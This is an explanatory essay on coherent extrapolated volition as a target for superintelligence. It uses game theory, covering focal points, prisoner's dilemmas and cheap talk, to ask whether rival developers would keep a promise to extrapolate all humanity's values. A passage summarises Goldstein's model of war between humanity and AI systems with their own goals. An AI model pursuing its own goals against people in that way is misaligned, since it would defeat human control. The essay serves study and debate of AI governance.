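# Focal Points, Enforcement and the Promise to Aim AI at Everyone's Values

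## The proposal and the game theory behind it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An AI with this goal would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while working at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

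CEV addresses both an ethical question, what a superintelligence should do, and a political one. Several companies, states or teams might be able to build the first superintelligence, and each has reason to worry about what the others would do with it. Some writers argue that these developers could all settle on the wishes of every living person as the obvious target, and would then have less reason to fight over who builds superintelligence first. They borrow the idea of a focal point from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

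### What the AI would aim at

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Giving it to him would fulfill his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, and "extrapolating" for working out what Fred would want if he knew better. This case is easy because Fred only lacks a fact. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he himself thinks can never justify killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

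Even after extrapolation, the wishes of billions of people will differ a great deal. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they do not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a site of explanatory essays, gives an example. Nearly everybody would, on reflection, object to an AI that turned people into paperclips, but no amount of reflection may bring them to agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Yudkowsky suggested weighing the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent. He also suggested that blocking something should take less agreement than bringing it about. These details were tentative,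 and the whole procedure was meant as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or scrap.

Arbital's article also warns that CEV is much too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI. It is meant for a later AI, built once its developers have good reason to trust their ability to give an AI a complicated goal. So developers who agree on CEV today are promising how they will act later, when one of them may be far more powerful than the rest.

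Somebody must also choose the extrapolation base, which is the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. An all-humanity target includes every living person, and CEV is the main example. An own-values target draws only on the values of the developer or a group the developer has chosen. Arbital also considers bases made up of all mammals, all thinking beings anywhere, the dead as well as the living, or only those who contributed to the project. The article includes only living people because that is a simple line to draw and covers everyone who has a part in present-day politics. If living people would, on reflection, want to protect animals or honour the dead, the AI would find that out by extrapolating their wishes.

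A superintelligence might be powerful enough to set the course of history permanently, and its builders choose its initial instructions, so people have a reason to fight over who builds it. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, and a team of al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a working AI. Even two decent developers who disagree about religion or liberty each have a reason to be first, because the loser will live under the values the winner chose. Arbital calls this kind of conflict a "slap-fight over who gets to rule the world", and one of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people alive today a motive for it.

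### Equilibria and three kinds of game

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Payoffs are numbers that represent how good each result is for each party. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium because a driver who switched to the right alone would risk a crash. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why equilibrium matters so much to theorists. If everyone believed a forecast of behaviour that was not an equilibrium, at least one person would do better by acting otherwise, so the forecast would fail because people believed it.

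A coordination game has several equilibria, and the parties' problem is to settle on the same one. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right work equally well, as long as everyone picks the same side. *Focal Points*, Janssen's (1998) survey of the research, uses the case of two people who want to meet in London and can each go to Marylebone or St Pancras station. Each gets 5 if they pick the same station and nothing if they do not. There are two equilibria, one at each station, and neither person prefers one to the other.

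An assurance game is a coordination game in which the parties care which outcome they coordinate on. Each party complies if it expects the others to, and departs otherwise. The glossary entry *Assurance Game* illustrates this with a story from Rousseau, in which two hunters can go after a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag is the better meal, but a man who hunts it by himself will probably go hungry. Each will join the stag hunt if he trusts the other to turn up.

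Trust is no help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by departing whatever the others do, though all prefer joint compliance to joint departure. Suppose two shopkeepers on one street would both like their Sundays free. If one closes, the other picks up all the trade by opening. If one opens, the other had better open too. They both end up behind the counter, wishing they were not. (The prison in the name comes from a story that Albert Tucker told to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Flood and Dresher had already had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950.)

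In notes accompanying the article, Myerson assigns numerical payoffs to both games. Each player can be friendly or aggressive, and the payoffs are symmetric between the players.

| Your payoff when | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| both of you are friendly | 5 | 3 |
| only you are friendly | 0 | 0 |
| only you are aggressive | 4 | 5 |
| both of you are aggressive | 2 | 2 |

In the assurance game, friendliness is the best response to a friendly partner (5 against 4) and aggression is the best response to an aggressive one (2 against 0), so mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria. A player who is unsure of the partner should be friendly only if the chance of friendliness in return is better than two in three, the point at which both choices have the same expected payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, aggression gives a higher payoff whether the partner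 is friendly (5 against 3) or aggressive (2 against 0), and the only equilibrium leaves both players with 2. Myerson writes of that game, "Suggestions of friendship cannot be trusted!"

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party wants to keep it as long as the others do, without any outside force. Two friends who arrange by phone to meet at St Pancras need no contract, because neither gains anything by going to Marylebone. The shopkeepers' agreement to close on Sundays is not self-enforcing, even if they shake hands on it, because each is better off breaking it. A self-enforcing agreement can still leave someone unhappy. Myerson models property as a game in which two people can each claim an object or let it go. A sole claimant gets 9, someone who lets it go gets 0, and if both claim it, they fight and get −1 each. Once both expect the first person to claim the object, the second does best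 to let it go, and may well resent it.

### Schelling's meeting place

If both London stations are equally good, how does anyone choose between them? In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) put a version of this problem to a few dozen people. You have to meet someone in New York City, but nobody has told you where, the two of you have no prior understanding about where to meet, and you can't communicate. The other person has the same instructions.

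Any place in the city would do, even a bench in Central Park, as long as both people went there. Schelling remarks that any solution is "correct" if enough people think so. Two people guessing at random among so many places would almost never meet, yet an absolute majority of Schelling's respondents picked the information booth at Grand Central Station. They also had to guess the hour, and virtually all of them chose noon.

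Schelling explains the reasoning with a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store. The husband cannot simply work out where his wife would go, because she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. An option on which people converge in this way is called a focal point, and the quality of standing out that makes it one is called salience.

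A focal point must be unique as well as noticeable. The couple cannot meet at the lost-and-found if the store has several. Schelling gave people a map with many crossroads and a single house and asked them to pick a meeting point. The eleven who chose the house all met, and the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. Janssen describes Michael Bacharach's later attempt to make the trade-off between noticeability and uniqueness exact. Two players each pick one of ten blocks and succeed if they pick the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red ones has a wavy grain that a player might miss. The wavy block is unique, so it is the perfect choice if both players notice it. Both will notice the yellow blocks, but if both choose yellow, they have only an even chance of matching. A player who sees the grain should therefore pick the wavy block only if the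 other player is more likely than not to have seen it too.

Salience also depends on who is choosing, and when. Students now almost never answer "Grand Central", but many of the people who gave that answer in the 1950s were students at Yale, where Schelling was teaching. Schelling explained half a century later, in an interview with Steelman (2005, *Thomas Schelling*), that the men's and women's colleges of New England were mostly separate in those days, so couples met in New York, where the trains came in.

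Schelling called his sample unscientific, but controlled experiments in the 1990s supported his findings. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, whose work Janssen reviews, asked people to name a car manufacturer, a mountain or a year while trying to match a partner's answer. Two participants picked at random had an 80 per cent chance of naming the same car manufacturer, 79 per cent for the mountain and 51 per cent for the year. People who answered without trying to match anyone agreed much less often.

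Focal points work here because each person already wants to be where the other is. If you owed the other person money and didn't want to meet, Grand Central at noon would be just as obvious a choice, and you would avoid it for that reason. Janssen notes that when one side's gain is the other's loss, it is rational to be unpredictable.

People can coordinate even when their interests partly conflict. Schelling also imagines two parachutists who must find each other to be rescued and who both dislike walking. If the map has one obvious meeting point, whoever landed farther from it walks the extra distance, because a long walk is better than no rescue. That parachutist would have preferred a different meeting point but, since the other is heading to this one, would still rather go there than anywhere else.

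### Selecting an equilibrium and creating one

Salience only selects among equilibria that already exist. Myerson argues that a social reformer can lead people from a bad equilibrium to a better one by changing what they expect of each other, but that "rational deviations" will undermine the reformer's plan if it is not an equilibrium. If the shopkeepers hung a banner across the street announcing that Sunday is the day of rest, everyone would see it, but each of them would still make more money by opening.

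Creating an equilibrium requires changing the payoffs. *The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu, 2018), a lecture on law and economics, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both comply, and a player who departs alone gets 8. A fine of 2 on departure cuts the 8 to 6, so compliance becomes the better choice. The prospect of a later game can have the same effect. In Myerson's example, two players play the prisoner's dilemma in the table and then the assurance game, and each resolves to be friendly until somebody is aggressive. A player who is aggressive in the first game gains 2 there but loses 3 in the second, so neither tries it. This works only if there is a second game and the injured player can still impose the loss.

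A fine also needs somebody to collect it. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite argue in *Laws and authority* that a law does not by itself change anyone's payoff. Other people do that by treating the lawbreaker differently, and they will do so only if they hold matching beliefs about what the law means. Basu's lecture adds the enforcer to the game as a third player, and the enlarged game has two equilibria. In one, the first two players comply and the enforcer is ready to fine them if they depart. In the other, they depart and the enforcer does nothing. The three players therefore have to select one of two existing equilibria, rather than create a new one between two players, so salience may matter after all. However, in Basu's numbers, once somebody has departed, the enforcer gets 2 for letting it pass and 1 for imposing the fine, so an enforcer who waits to see what happens will not impose it.

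A developer departs if it promises an all-humanity target and then installs a target based on its own values. Enforcement is anything that penalizes or prevents departure, including law, sabotage, withdrawal of support and technical locks. One question is whether joint commitment to an all-humanity target is an equilibrium, meaning that a developer that expects its rivals to keep their word does best by keeping its own, even after winning the race. Advocates have used terms from two different kinds of game. Arbital calls extrapolating everyone the obvious "Schelling point", or focal point, a concept from coordination games. Yudkowsky wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a focal point gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate.

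If the all-humanity target is an equilibrium, it may be one of several, and salience might not pick it out. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's article lists some competitors, which are equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, weight in proportion to present influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight for the people of future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these stands out enough to end the argument. Even if an all-humanity target were the most conspicuous goal, the winner might still be better off departing from it. It is also possible that every developer would stick to that target but would stick to half a dozen others just as readily.

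## The case that an obvious target removes the reason to fight

### Advice with the names deleted

Yudkowsky's argument that CEV would leave people with less to fight over starts with Dennis, a man who thinks he ought to own the world. Dennis calls CEV unfair because he thinks fairness means he gets everything. Yudkowsky asks other people whether they would want the programmer of a superintelligence to listen to Dennis. Each of them might want the world for themselves, but Yudkowsky says he will delete an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. An adviser who can't say "give it to me" has nothing to gain from a rule that gives the world to whoever demands it, so even a completely selfish adviser should tell the programmer to ignore people like Dennis.

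People would give that advice to somebody else who was building the AI. The programmer is in a different position, because only the programmer can delete the programmer's own name. Yudkowsky's next example gives a reason for deleting it.

Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. He expects that an ordinary team would botch the technical work and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, so he supposes an extraordinary team that can solve the technical problem. Its members still want Islam to conquer the United States and spread across the galaxies, but they know that they are not wise, and they dread making a mistake that would horrify the Muslim scholars of the future. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out its teachings would be useless,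 because he would refuse, and he might misread it if he tried. They need advice that could save a person from errors he doesn't know he is making. To persuade him to take it, they would point out that he would want them to follow it too.

Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, and to work out what he would want if he knew more and had grown up further alongside the rest of humanity. They couldn't get him to extrapolate only Muslims' wishes, so they would ask him to extrapolate everyone's. Because only a quarter of the world is Muslim, they might also ask him to extrapolate far enough that, as they expect, everybody would see that Islam is true. Then they would follow the same advice themselves. Yudkowsky says he chose his own plan by asking what he would tell the terrorists to do.

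Yudkowsky is unsure whether careful teams like these would have anything left to fight over. He sets aside every project run by a Dennis who wants to take over the world, and every project without the caution to fear that it might be mistaken. Of the remaining projects, which would prefer not to give people a motive to fight, he writes, "I honestly don't know." He guesses they would agree that they couldn't tell whether they had anything to fight over, and could agree not to care until they found out. Their choices would be technical, with no mention of Democrats or Republicans or of who gets Alsace-Lorraine. Yudkowsky offers to pick the random number that starts the AI by rolling thirteen dice. Even if that number happened to make somebody ruler of Australia, nobody could know in advance which number to fight for.

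This filter is a strong assumption. It excludes developers who would aim AI at their own values, whether from ambition or from certainty that they are right, and those are the developers everyone else had most reason to fear would win. For the remaining teams to stand down, each must also know that the others passed the filter, because a careful team that mistakes another careful team for Dennis has as much reason to race as before. The question was hypothetical in 2004, when Yudkowsky knew of only a handful of AI projects that might try, and at most one with the caution he had in mind.

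### Alice's appeal to Carol

Arbital's article offers an argument that doesn't require everyone to be so scrupulous. It begins with two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI built with the other's figure or with one in between. But because each expects to be proved right, they could agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it find the answer. They will find it easier to agree before the AI has produced a result.

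There may be no single right answer about values for the AI to find, and Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated wishes to differ however long they reflect. Alice would like the AI to follow hers, and she needs the backing of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. She can tell them that justice is on her side, but Bob can say the same, and she has no results to point to because no AI has yet worked out what either of them would want. The only reason she can offer that matters to them is that her extrapolated wishes are more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. But if Carol backs Alice for that reason, Carol wants the AI to follow her own extrapolated wishes, and she would do better to have them counted directly than to rely on Alice's being similar. Dennis and Evelyn can reason in the same way. Alice therefore can't win the others over to a target that leaves them out, and the obvious target that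 includes them all is everyone's extrapolated wishes.

Alice could also propose to Carol and Dennis that the AI extrapolate the three of them and ignore Bob and Evelyn, which would give each of the three a bigger say. Bob could then offer Dennis better terms to change sides, and Alice could bid again. Since a better offer can break up any majority, the five might include everyone to stop the bargaining. They might also settle on the first three who happened to trust one another.

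Some people may care too much about one issue to accept an equal say. An animal-rights campaigner, for example, might want to seize control of the AI to make sure it protected animals. Arbital answers that CEV need not be a majority vote. Most of humanity would probably get little out of hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. One way to arrange this is a kind of parliament in which delegates can use most of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this kind of parliament for settling conflicts between ethical theories.

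The details of such a parliament could be worth fighting over. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's criticism of Bostrom's original version, in which each delegate has some chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want everyone else to suffer, and that each of the others values the best future at 1 and that suffering at −100. If negotiations fail, the others face a 99 per cent chance of at most 1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, which averages −0.01 at best. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody should use this fallback as the starting point for negotiations, and added that he might not have spotted the problem himself.

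### Two enemies who both expect to win

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives two reasons why CEV might reduce conflict. Under CEV, the programmers and their sponsors have no more influence over the content of the outcome than anyone else, so people have less to gain from being the programmer. Bostrom also thinks that people with opposite views could each support CEV in the hope of getting everything they want.

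He imagines a member of the Afghan Taliban arguing with a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would be happy with a compromise that let girls go to school only up to ninth grade, or one that educated Swedish girls but not Afghan ones. But both might accept CEV. The Taliban member is convinced that his religion is true and that there are good reasons to believe it, so he expects people to accept it once they are less prejudiced and have studied scripture more. The Humanist expects the same people, under the same conditions, to adopt humanism.

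At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement depends on overconfidence. A Taliban member who suspected that educated people tend to lose their faith would have good reason to refuse. The agreement also depends on nobody knowing the result yet, as the two physicists' agreement did.

Bostrom wants to prevent conflict partly because of its effect on safety. Suppose several equally capable teams are racing and every precaution slows a team down. The team that takes the fewest precautions will win, and in equilibrium every team takes none. Teams that think they would lose everything they care about by coming second will take whatever risks they need to get ahead, whereas teams with a stake in one another's success can be careful even if it slows them down. If all the teams trusted one another to aim AI at everyone's wishes, each would have such a stake.

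Bostrom doesn't think CEV would remove every motive for conflict. A selfish person, group or nation could still get a larger share of the future by keeping others out of the extrapolation base. To justify this, they might argue that whoever paid for the AI deserves to own the results. Bostrom thinks this is probably false, because the project endangers everyone on Earth without their consent and owes them so much compensation that only a share of the benefits could cover it. He takes more seriously the argument that much of humanity has evil preferences, though he suspects that the people quickest to exclude others may have more darkness in them than most.

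The remaining motive affects even people who aren't selfish. Two groups might both sincerely intend to carry out humanity's CEV, but each believe the other's AI will malfunction. Each could then fight to stop the other from launching, even though they agree completely on the target. Bostrom hopes they would find a better way than war to discover which of them was right.

### One vote for each living person

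*Moral Alignment* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, proposed that developers should align AI with the good of all sentient beings. One reader commented that CEV is unjust because only humans get to be a source of values. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that complaints like this confuse morality with game theory. In his view, everyone would ideally like the AI to extrapolate only their own wishes, and if you care about animals, your own extrapolated wishes already include that concern. He argued that you include other people in the extrapolation base because you need their cooperation to get the AI built, which you don't need from a shrimp. He described living humans as "a natural coalition" who together control what future AI systems will care about.

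This reasoning doesn't obviously lead to a base that includes every living person, because nobody needs the cooperation of a baby or an uncontacted tribe either. Arbital's article includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, they will have to live in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

Habryka defends giving every living human one vote mainly because the rule is simple. A sceptic in the thread thought it far more likely that a few powerful people would negotiate shares weighted towards themselves, and could not think of any bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight. Habryka answered that any reasonable division is so much better than a fight for world domination that he wouldn't want to quibble over the shares. But as a proposal gets more complicated, people find it harder to coordinate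 on it and are more tempted to settle the argument by racing to build the AI first. Another commenter imagined vegans asking for animals to be included, Mormons for God and ancestor worshippers for their dead great-grandparents, each refusing to join without their own clause. Habryka said one vote each was the most obvious rule he could think of, and that he would back a more obvious one if somebody found it.

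Habryka also found it implausible that the powerful could take much larger shares without other people panicking and racing, and the future being lost as a result. If so, the realistic alternative to equal shares is often no agreement. He offered this as a personal judgement, and another commenter asked whether anyone had even a semi-rigorous argument that racing would end so badly.

Habryka pointed to democracy as a precedent, arguing that much of the world already governs itself by something close to "one person, one vote", so extending it to a superintelligence would be a fairly small step. One commenter objected that no country holds a referendum before firing nuclear weapons. Habryka replied that a nuclear attack leaves no time for one, whereas choosing an AI's values should not be so urgent. A deeper objection was that liberal governments have done well because free and educated people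 produce more, and that advantage need not last. A developer with a superintelligence might have no use for anybody's work, and so lack one of the reasons governments have had for sharing power.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares recommend the same extrapolation base for the same reason in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call all living humans "the obvious default coordination point", on which many people who disagree about other things could agree, but they don't present this choice as ideal.

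Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless advise world leaders to put off the question of whose values a superintelligence should serve. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence any particular goal, so they expect whoever built one first would have no say in what it did and would die along with everyone else. Debating the question makes superintelligence look like a prize, and leaders who believe the winner gets to choose have a reason to race. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, which people can support whether or not they like CEV, and they don't want an argument about CEV to get in the way. If leaders ever have to discuss what a superintelligence is for, they should avoid any proposal that would encourage others to race or to break a treaty.

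If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, agreeing on a target would do little to calm a race today, because the racers are mistaken about what the winner would get. The agreement would start to matter once somebody learned how to aim a superintelligence, which is also when a developer could first install its own values instead.

### Agreeing on the target and keeping to it

Most of these arguments are about people who have yet to choose a target. The advice with the names deleted, Alice's appeal, the rival hopes of the Taliban member and the Humanist, and the simplicity of one vote each are all reasons rivals might agree to extrapolate everyone's values. But a developer that has already won may no longer need anyone's agreement. The same writers say less about why such a developer would keep its promise, and much of what they do say concerns its conscience.

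Yudkowsky holds that programmers have an absolute duty not to adjust a CEV once it is running, because that would amount to taking over the world. They may still shut it down, or let a single "Last Judge" look at the result and decide whether to go ahead. Arbital's article illustrates the temptation to make adjustments with ancient Greeks who build a CEV, look at the future it would bring about, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look, they might miss a fault that turns the world into paperclips. The article suggests letting one volunteer look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nothing else gets out. This would stop the programmers from using what the volunteer saw to adjust the result to their own taste, but they could still give the AI a different goal in the first place.

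The same article also proposes some protection for the project's contributors. The AI would extrapolate their wishes separately and let them accept or reject the outcome for all humanity, but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, this time dropping the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had the power to. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. A developer with this veto has less to fear from keeping its promise, but everyone else has to accept that only the contributors have it.

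Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, relies more heavily on character. He expects that people capable of building a safe superintelligence will also tend not to want to impose their values on the world, because both take unusual competence and sanity. As evidence, he points out that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid this. He adds that his own CEV includes concern for fairness and for humanity choosing its own future, so an AI that extrapolated only his values might decide to extrapolate everyone's. He guesses that the two targets would differ little, if at all. If that were true of every developer, it would hardly matter who won or whether they kept their word.

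But rivals would have to believe it of one another, and a developer planning to aim its AI at its own values could say exactly the same things. It may not be true even of sincere people. One commenter beneath the essay argued that reflection can lead people to many places, like train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate, and that there is no neutral way to choose which line to follow. A defender of the essay replied that most people would probably converge on large questions such as slavery, and that where tastes differ, the universe has room for people to live in different ways.

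Bostrom focuses more on incentives and timing. A project that credibly promised to share the benefits with everyone would probably attract more supporters and fewer enemies, so it might gain from making the promise. He recommends starting early, while nobody knows which project will win, because once the leader can see that it is ahead, it is harder to argue that sharing is in its interest. Bostrom therefore proposes that people begin by endorsing a general principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Companies could add a "windfall clause", a promise to share with everyone any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year. Such a promise costs almost nothing today because hardly any company expects to earn that much. He thinks that widespread promises of this kind would give humanity a valuable guarantee, "insofar as the commitments could be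 trusted". He adds that the general principle could later become law and treaty, and that it would eventually need to be turned into specific, verifiable requirements.

Simplicity might help with verification. Habryka describes an AI's instructions as a natural bottleneck for auditing, and thinks this favours simple principles. Inspectors could more easily check for a rule that counts everyone equally than for a long list of negotiated shares, provided the developer gave them access and the AI would follow the instructions they saw.

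Arbital's article also calls for more than an obvious target. In its example, Alice, Bob and Carol agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that will be developed later. The article proposes that the three set up commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to make sure that Dennis and Evelyn are still working on CEV when that AI is developed. It doesn't specify what those mechanisms would be or who would run them.

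## The objection that being obvious gives no winner a reason to comply

The best-known doubt about whether anyone would stick to CEV appears in notes that Katja Grace wrote in 2015 for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Grace credits the LessWrong writer cousin_it with the argument, which is that CEV does nothing to prevent a fight over a superintelligence. People who are disposed to honour others' wishes wouldn't fight even if nobody had ever thought of CEV. Those without that disposition have no reason to favour CEV, because it would give most of the future to people whose wishes they don't care about.

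Yudkowsky's Dennis can see that "everybody" is the obvious answer to whose wishes should count, but he prefers a different answer. People with better motives can do the same. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on LessWrong, compares extrapolating all of humankind with extrapolating only a chosen subset. It gives the universal option "full marks" as a Schelling point but still recommends the subset.

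### Two developers with even odds

Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. Each values the future at 1 if the superintelligence is aimed at that developer's own values, 0 if it is aimed at the rival's, and 0.6 if it is aimed at everyone's. The 0.6 is only for illustration, and a real developer might value sharing much more or much less. Both have promised to aim the superintelligence at everyone's values.

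If both developers keep the promise, each gets 0.6 whoever wins. If only the first intends to break it, that developer gets 1 when it wins and 0.6 when its rival wins. Each is equally likely to win, so the first developer averages 0.8. The rival gets 0.6 when it wins and nothing when it loses, for an average of 0.3. If both intend to break the promise, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5.

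| What the developers do | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| both keep the promise | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| only the first departs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| only the second departs | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| both depart | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer that expects its rival to keep the promise can raise its own payoff from 0.6 to 0.8 by breaking it. If it expects its rival to break the promise, it can raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.5 by breaking it too. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both break the promise and get 0.5, although each would get 0.6 if both kept it.

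Departing gains a developer 0.2 on average, whatever its rival plans to do. The developer wins half the time, and it then gets 1 instead of 0.6. Its rival's plans don't matter in that case, because a rival that has lost can't act on them. When the developer loses, its own choice of target has no effect. A developer with only a one in ten chance of winning would still gain 0.04 by planning to depart.

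The same reasoning holds for any value of the all-humanity target below 1. Below 0.5, though, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers would rather gamble on winning than share, even if each were certain that the other would keep the agreement.

If CEV is worth 0.6 to a developer, the second half of cousin_it's dilemma needs a correction. Before the race, even a developer with no interest in honouring anyone's wishes has a reason to favour CEV, because a guaranteed 0.6 is better than an even chance of everything or nothing. But once it has won, it has no reason to comply. Such a developer could sign the promise and sincerely campaign for a world in which everyone had to keep it, then break it after winning.

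### The winner chooses last and alone

In the table, both developers choose a target, but only the winner will carry out its choice. After the race, the winner compares payoffs of 1 and 0.6 and picks a target. Nobody else's choice affects its payoff, so it is no longer playing a game and has nobody to coordinate with.

Schelling's strangers in New York went to Grand Central because each expected to find the other there. If one of them could summon the other to any spot in the city, that stranger would name the most convenient café, even though Grand Central at noon would be just as obvious. A winning developer has that kind of power over the loser. Salience helps people choose among several equilibria, but here there is only one, in which the winner departs from the all-humanity target. Publicizing that target, or writing it into every company's charter, would not change the comparison between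 1 and 0.6. It might help outsiders agree on when to punish a developer, but then the winner would comply because of the punishment.

Having to choose a target while the race is still on makes little difference to the developer's incentives. The choice matters only if the developer wins, so the developer can decide as if it had already won. An early choice would change those incentives only if rivals could see it and respond.

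Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a similar problem from the study of war. In its model, two sides can either fight over some resources or agree to divide them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so peace is better for both. They may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep to the terms, and trust is especially hard when the balance of power is shifting, because a side that will be much stronger next year can be expected to want different terms then. Goldstein is writing about a war between humanity and AI systems with their own goals, but rival developers face an extreme version of the same shift, because they have to keep their promise when one of them has become far stronger than the other.

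Goldstein treats missing focal points as a separate cause of war. Two armies might both be willing to spare civilians or stay behind a border, but if one side has no civilians and no territory, they may find no limit that both recognise. A well-known goal for AI could give developers who are looking for terms something they all recognise, but it would not stop the winner from becoming too powerful to be held to those terms.

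In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique, Brian Tomasik predicts more bluntly that the winner would not comply. He finds it absurd to imagine the US military adopting CEV while developing advanced AI. He expects it to choose a goal that keeps the United States dominant, and China to do the equivalent. He expects a company's AI to follow the values of the few people with the most power over the project. Tomasik offers this as a judgement about how power works, without much evidence for the particular case. He later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, but still thought anything like pure CEV was unlikely.

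Tomasik also considers an argument for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. If your rival reasons as you do, your decision to keep the promise is a sign that your rival will keep it too, so you are choosing between 0.6 each if you both keep it and 0.5 each if you both break it. Tomasik is almost certain that his own decision to work towards CEV would not lead everyone else to do the same. In the example, a developer who reasoned this way would keep the promise only if it thought its rival more than five-sixths likely to make the same choice, which is a lot to expect of, say, a company and an army. The developer would also have to stand by its decision after winning, when what its rival would have done no longer affected its payoff.

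A reader raised Bostrom's worry that leaving people out would start a race and lead to careless mistakes. If so, all the developers have a strong reason to want an inclusive agreement before the race. But a winner that finishes the race with a working AI has already escaped those mistakes, so avoiding them is no longer a reason to share.

### What a promise tells a rival

Developers can talk to one another for years before anyone wins. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, study messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that don't bind the sender and that can't be verified. They disagree both with economists who had dismissed such messages as worthless and with those who had assumed that people who can talk will reach the best equilibrium available.

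In Farrell and Rabin's example of talk that works, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she will want to go there, because he will be there. Farrell and Rabin call a message like this "self-committing". It is also "self-signaling", because Susan would want Roberto to believe it only if it were true. If she were going somewhere else, misleading him would leave her eating alone, so he can safely believe her.

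A developer's promise to install the all-humanity target fails on both counts. The developer does better by breaking the promise even if its rival believes it. It also wants its rival to keep the same promise whatever it plans to do itself, because the rival's compliance raises the developer's payoff by 0.3 in either case (from 0.3 to 0.6 if the developer complies, and from 0.5 to 0.8 if it does not). It would therefore make the promise whether or not it meant it. Farrell and Rabin say the same about two partners in a joint enterprise who would each rather leave the hard work to the other. Slacking remains the better choice for each partner however long they talk.

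Changing the payoffs until keeping the promise is an equilibrium may not be enough. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that people may be unable to reach an equilibrium by talking, even one they would both like. He used a version of the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin retell with hunters called Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets 0, and the other gets 8 because she has the rabbits to herself.

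Artemis announces that she will hunt the stag. If she means it, she wants Calliope to join her, because she will then get 9 instead of 0. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt the stag, because she will then get 8 instead of 7. She would make the same announcement in both cases, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Myerson's assurance game has the same feature, since an aggressive player gets 4 from a friendly partner and only 2 from an aggressive one.

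An agreement to hunt the stag is self-enforcing in the usual sense, since each hunter wants to keep it if the other will. Aumann objects that making the agreement gives neither hunter a new reason to expect the other to keep it.

Calliope also needs to be very sure that Artemis will hunt the stag. In *Trust and Risk in Games of Partial Information*, Clark (2013) calculates that if *p* is the chance that Artemis does so, Calliope can expect 9*p* from joining her and 7 + *p* from hunting rabbits. The stag is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 7/8.

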